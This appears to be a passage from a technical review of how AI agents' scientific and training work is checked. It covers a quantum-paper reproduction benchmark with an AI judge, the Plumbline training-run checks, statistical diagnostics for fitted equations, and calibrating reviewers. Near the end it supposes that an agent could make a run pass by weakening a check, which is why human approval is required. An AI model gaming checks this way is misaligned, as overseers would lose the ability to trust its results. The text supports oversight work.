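One critical issue is enough to fail the attempt. A number that the judge can't trace is critical, and so is a result outside its tolerance, even if the agent's report describes the approximation behind it. Colours and legend position are not critical.

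One of the 60 papers shows why the trail has to reach the formula. The paper studies a quantum kernel, K, which measures how similar two inputs are on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of its figures plots the variance of K. No quantity between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 0.25. If m is its mean, then K² is never larger than K, so:

variance = mean of K² − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m) ≤ 0.25

For two qubits, the figure showed 0.49, but the curve was mislabeled. The released code had calculated the variance of a distance, C, where K = exp(−γC) and γ is a constant. A reviewer who checked only whether the plotted number was in the data would have found it there and missed the error.

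The second problem, which nobody solved, was that rerunning the released code for 12 qubits gave variances less than a tenth of the published ones in the two shallowest circuits. Trying 3,000 other selections of input images suggested that the choice of images wasn't the reason. The experts removed the paper from the benchmark.

To find such papers, an auditing agent searched 3,376 of the judge's verdicts for criteria that even the strongest agents had failed. It flagged 19 papers, and experts confirmed problems in 18 of them. Its flags were therefore very reliable, but the study doesn't give the share of flawed papers that it caught. The auditing agent would have missed errors that no criterion covered and errors that the judged agents had reproduced.

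Du and colleagues also built their own research system, which tests its code on the smallest case with an exact solution before running any large calculation. A critic then checks each part of the work to see where the numbers came from. With this system, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reproduced 85% of the results in the remaining 59 papers, compared with 68% without it. The critic rejected more than half of the intermediate results, so the checks probably helped. But the system also had a planner and a memory of past failures, and the researchers had used five of the 59 tasks to develop it, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the checks.

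### Tracing a fault in a training run

Plumbline lets an agent choose the tests but not decide what counts as a pass. The rules are fixed for each version of the system, and each check compares one part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, one check compares the text that reaches the network with the text the model's official release would produce. If a comparison can't be completed, the result is inconclusive, not a pass.

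Such comparisons were the first check to catch 29 of the 32 silent problems. In one case, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of certain weight matrices. The matrices are square, so checking their shape couldn't reveal the swap. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell, and the run passed the checks on overall behaviour, which didn't look at the loss value. A reviewer who knew the right starting value would have noticed the error, but one who judged only the shape of the loss curve might have missed it.

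In another case, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step stayed the same, but the loss looked normal. The run stored its weights in bfloat16, which has two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, so a typical update was far too small to reach the next number, and rounding cancelled it.

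Rounding also makes exact agreement impossible for some quantities, such as the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. Plumbline therefore measures the relative difference from the reference:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the gradient from the training code, g_ref is the gradient from the model's official implementation, and the bars stand for overall size. The check fails if s is more than four times the measured noise, which is the difference between two identical runs or between low and high precision, whichever is larger. In training runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash split across eight processors, some weights received eight times their correct gradient, which would make s equal to 7 for those weights alone.

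Setting the limit at four times the noise has some support. In steps with no known defect, the error was at most 3.44 times the noise, which leaves a small margin. Wen and colleagues also report that in steps that had a defect and failed, the error was at least 4.35 times the noise. This second figure is less informative, because any step that fails must be above four, and it doesn't show how many defects fall below the limit.

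When a check fails or a run crashes, the agent forms a hypothesis about the cause, picks the test that could reject it with the least effort, and narrows the search from the whole run to a line of code. In one case, a job training DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines ran normally on short texts but crashed when it ran out of memory on texts of up to 4,914 tokens. The logs showed single requests for hundreds of gibibytes of memory, but not which operation made them.

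The size of the requests suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text. The agent tested this on one machine, where the crash recurred within about three minutes, even with the model divided up differently. That ruled out communication between the machines. The agent then read the code and found a step that reserves memory for this many values, at two bytes each:

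(b·L) × (b·n) × 512

Here b is the number of texts processed together, L is their length and n is the number of stored entries per text. For four texts of 4,914 tokens each, with as many entries as tokens, the formula gives 368 gibibytes. A small run on an ordinary processor confirmed the behaviour, and the formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly. The search took about half an hour on one machine.

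To confirm a cause or a fix, the agent reruns the failed job with one change and with the debugging tools off. The diagnosis ends with a new check that would catch the same problem next time. Wen and colleagues report a cause, and a fix or workaround, for each of the 61 problems. However, a human reviewer approved the plans and confirmed each problem, and they don't count the agent's wrong hypotheses. Their results show that the procedure works with supervision, but not how often the agent would be right alone.

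### Wrong equation, poor experiment or unfinished training?

*Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (Fock, August 2026) gives a fixed procedure for diagnosing, without a language model, networks that learn a physical coefficient from data. Its test case is heat spreading along a rod. The temperature is a sum of three waves, which fade with diffusion rates of 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020, but the fitted equation allows only one rate. The fit gives 0.0070, 30% below the nominal value of 0.010. Yet its prediction error is only 1.36 times the noise in the data, and with noisier data the error falls below the noise, so a plot of predictions against measurements could look fine.

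The procedure uses three statistics. One tests whether the residuals look like noise. If the equation is right, they should be no larger at points where the prediction depends strongly on the coefficient. Let r be the residual at a point, χ the amount by which the prediction there changes with the coefficient, and σ² the variance of the residuals. The main part of the test is the average over all points of:

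(χ²/σ²) × (r²/σ² − 1)

This should be close to zero. The full test adds a term for curvature and compares the average with its scatter. In 30 simulated datasets, the test wrongly rejected the right equation once and rejected the wrong equation every time.

Another statistic asks whether the experiment could measure a coefficient that the simple equation leaves out, such as a separate rate for the third wave:

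T = (rate / its standard error)²

When that wave had an amplitude of 0.1, T was 2,159, so the standard error would be about 2% of the rate (1/√2,159). At an amplitude of 0.001, T fell to 0.216 and the standard error rose to more than twice the rate. With T below 1, passing the residual test is weak evidence that the rate is right, because even a badly wrong rate would barely show in the data.

The last statistic compares coefficients fitted to separate stretches of time, which should agree if the equation is right. When the wrong equation was used, the fitted rate fell from 0.0093 in the first quarter to 0.0066 in the last.

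| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both the network and a conventional fit fail the residual test | Wrong equation | Change the equation |
| Only the network fails it | Unfinished optimisation | Train the network further |
| The residual test passes, but T is below 1 | Uninformative experiment | Change the experiment |
| Both pass, but the coefficient varies over time, also in a conventional fit | Wrong equation, or a coefficient that really changes | Change the equation |
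| No test fails | None found | None |

The conventional fit in the first two rows solves the same equation without a network, so unfinished training cannot affect it. When Fock trained 200 networks with the correct equation, the residual test rejected 30 of them but only 4 of the conventional fits. Three changes to the training, including four times the budget for one optimiser, did not solve the problem. They left 5, 6 and 22 of 30 networks rejected, compared with 7 before.

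Fock also reports what its tests miss. The residual test rejected every wrong fit when noise was at or below 7% of the signal, but only 30% of them when noise was 14%. When the equation lacked a reaction term, detection was 93% at one strength of the term, 7% at a slightly greater strength, and 100% beyond that. The comparison over time caught every case at the strength where detection fell to 7%. Noise correlated from one moment to the next caused up to 11 false alarms in 30. The abstract includes the warning that "silence certifies nothing", meaning that a fit can pass the tests and still be wrong. All of these results come from one equation with a known solution.

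### When the check is unreliable

Checks contain bugs, as CFD Forge's two false alarms showed, and they cover only the errors somebody foresaw. They also need a reference implementation to compare against. Plumbline had no usable reference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so it did not judge that model's layers. If the training code and the reference share code, a bug in the shared part affects both, and the comparison can't reveal it.

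Error estimators try to do without a reference solution. In *ANCHOR*, by Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), a network advances a simulation step by step, and a conventional solver takes over when the estimated error grows too large. The estimate is a running average of the residual, divided by the size of the solution:

estimate now = a × (current residual) + (1 − a) × (previous estimate)

Roy and colleagues point out that a low average error over many test cases does not guarantee a low error on the one case an engineer needs. They report that their error estimate correlated strongly with the true error on six equations, but a strong correlation is not enough to choose a threshold. With a fixed threshold, the estimate lagged behind the true error late in the run for systems that lose energy, so they made the threshold adaptive.

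An estimator can also stop being reliable when the network it checks improves. Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues studied this in *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions* (September 2026), using two soft structures that bend in a magnetic field. A neural operator, a network that predicts the solution for a whole range of inputs, predicted how each structure would deform. A formula estimated the error from the residual, one extra linear calculation and the distance to earlier data. The system accepted a prediction if the estimated error was within tolerance.

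The researchers tested one structure, a gripper, with softer material and larger forces than in training. The network became inaccurate, but the estimator accepted no bad predictions. They then trained the network further on 16 conventional simulations and refitted the estimator. The median error fell from 5.1 to 1.1 times the tolerance. But under the mildest of four test conditions, the estimator now accepted between one and three bad predictions out of 21 in each of five repeats, even though it had been fitted on data from very similar conditions.

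The estimator also rejected accurate predictions. One retrained network was accurate on all 30 ordinary test cases, but its estimator accepted only 12. For the other structure, before any retraining, the estimator accepted two of 30 predictions, one good and one bad.

Judging the predictions only by the choices of magnetic field they led to would have hidden the bad ones. Under the mildest condition, adding the accepted predictions led to much better choices than using four conventional simulations alone. Jha and colleagues conclude that a more accurate network doesn't make the acceptance of its predictions reliable. A reviewing model calls for the same caution, because its error rates apply to the kind of work on which they were measured, and upgrading the agent that produces the work can change them.

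### Testing the reviewer first

Before relying on a reviewer, whether a model or a piece of code, somebody should find out whether it can tell good from bad in the same setting. The order matters:

1. **Run a sound case through the whole review.** If it fails, the fault may lie in the plots, the files or the written requirement.
2. **Repeat the sound case without changes.** The spread shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
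3. **Plant a fault and run the experiment again.** The reviewer should now object, and for the right reason.
4. **Mix faulty and sound cases without labels.** Only then do the detection and false alarm rates mean much.

GPT-5.5's test on fluid simulations failed at the first step because of four false alarms. Fixing the setup then would have made the 14 detections far more informative.

The second step produced one of Plumbline's clearest findings. After a pause and restart, one model's loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%, too little for chance to explain the gap. The optimiser had lost its step count. Fock's residual test also needed a measured baseline. The textbook threshold of 3.84 failed its calibration test, so Fock simulated data from the fitted equation and got a threshold of about 2.4.

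Plumbline builds the third step into some of its checks. When a tolerance might hide a fault, the check adds a fault to a copy of its input and passes only if it detects that fault. Plumbline also sets every weight to NaN ("not a number") before loading a model, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. A reviewing model needs new test cases after its prompt changes, because whoever changed the prompt has already seen the old ones.

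### Where an expert is still needed

Even the list of criteria can be wrong. One of the 60 quantum papers measured how well a method separated two groups of quantum states, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its figure had a vertical axis from 0.5 to 1, and the first version of the criteria required the same axis. But the agents that followed the paper's description got values below 0.3 for the deepest circuits. One agent kept the axis, so part of its curve was cut off, and others extended it. The judge treated missing curves as critical in some runs and accepted longer axes in others.

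The gap arose because the released code combined the data from each depth with the data from all shallower circuits, which made the separation at greater depths look better than it was. The experts had to judge whether a reproduction should follow the paper's description or its code, since no calculation could settle it. They chose the description, allowed the longer axis and checked only whether the method's performance fell and a rival method did better. All three agents shown in the paper then passed, although their values were still far below the published ones. The experts' decision is reasonable if the aim is to compare the methods, but it also made the test easier to pass.

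Plumbline reserves similar decisions for people. A human must approve any fix that changes what a check validates, since an agent could otherwise make a run pass by weakening the check. Wen and colleagues have considered comparing the training code for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with itself under different settings. This comparison would miss any fault that all the settings share, so Plumbline records the result but gives no verdict.
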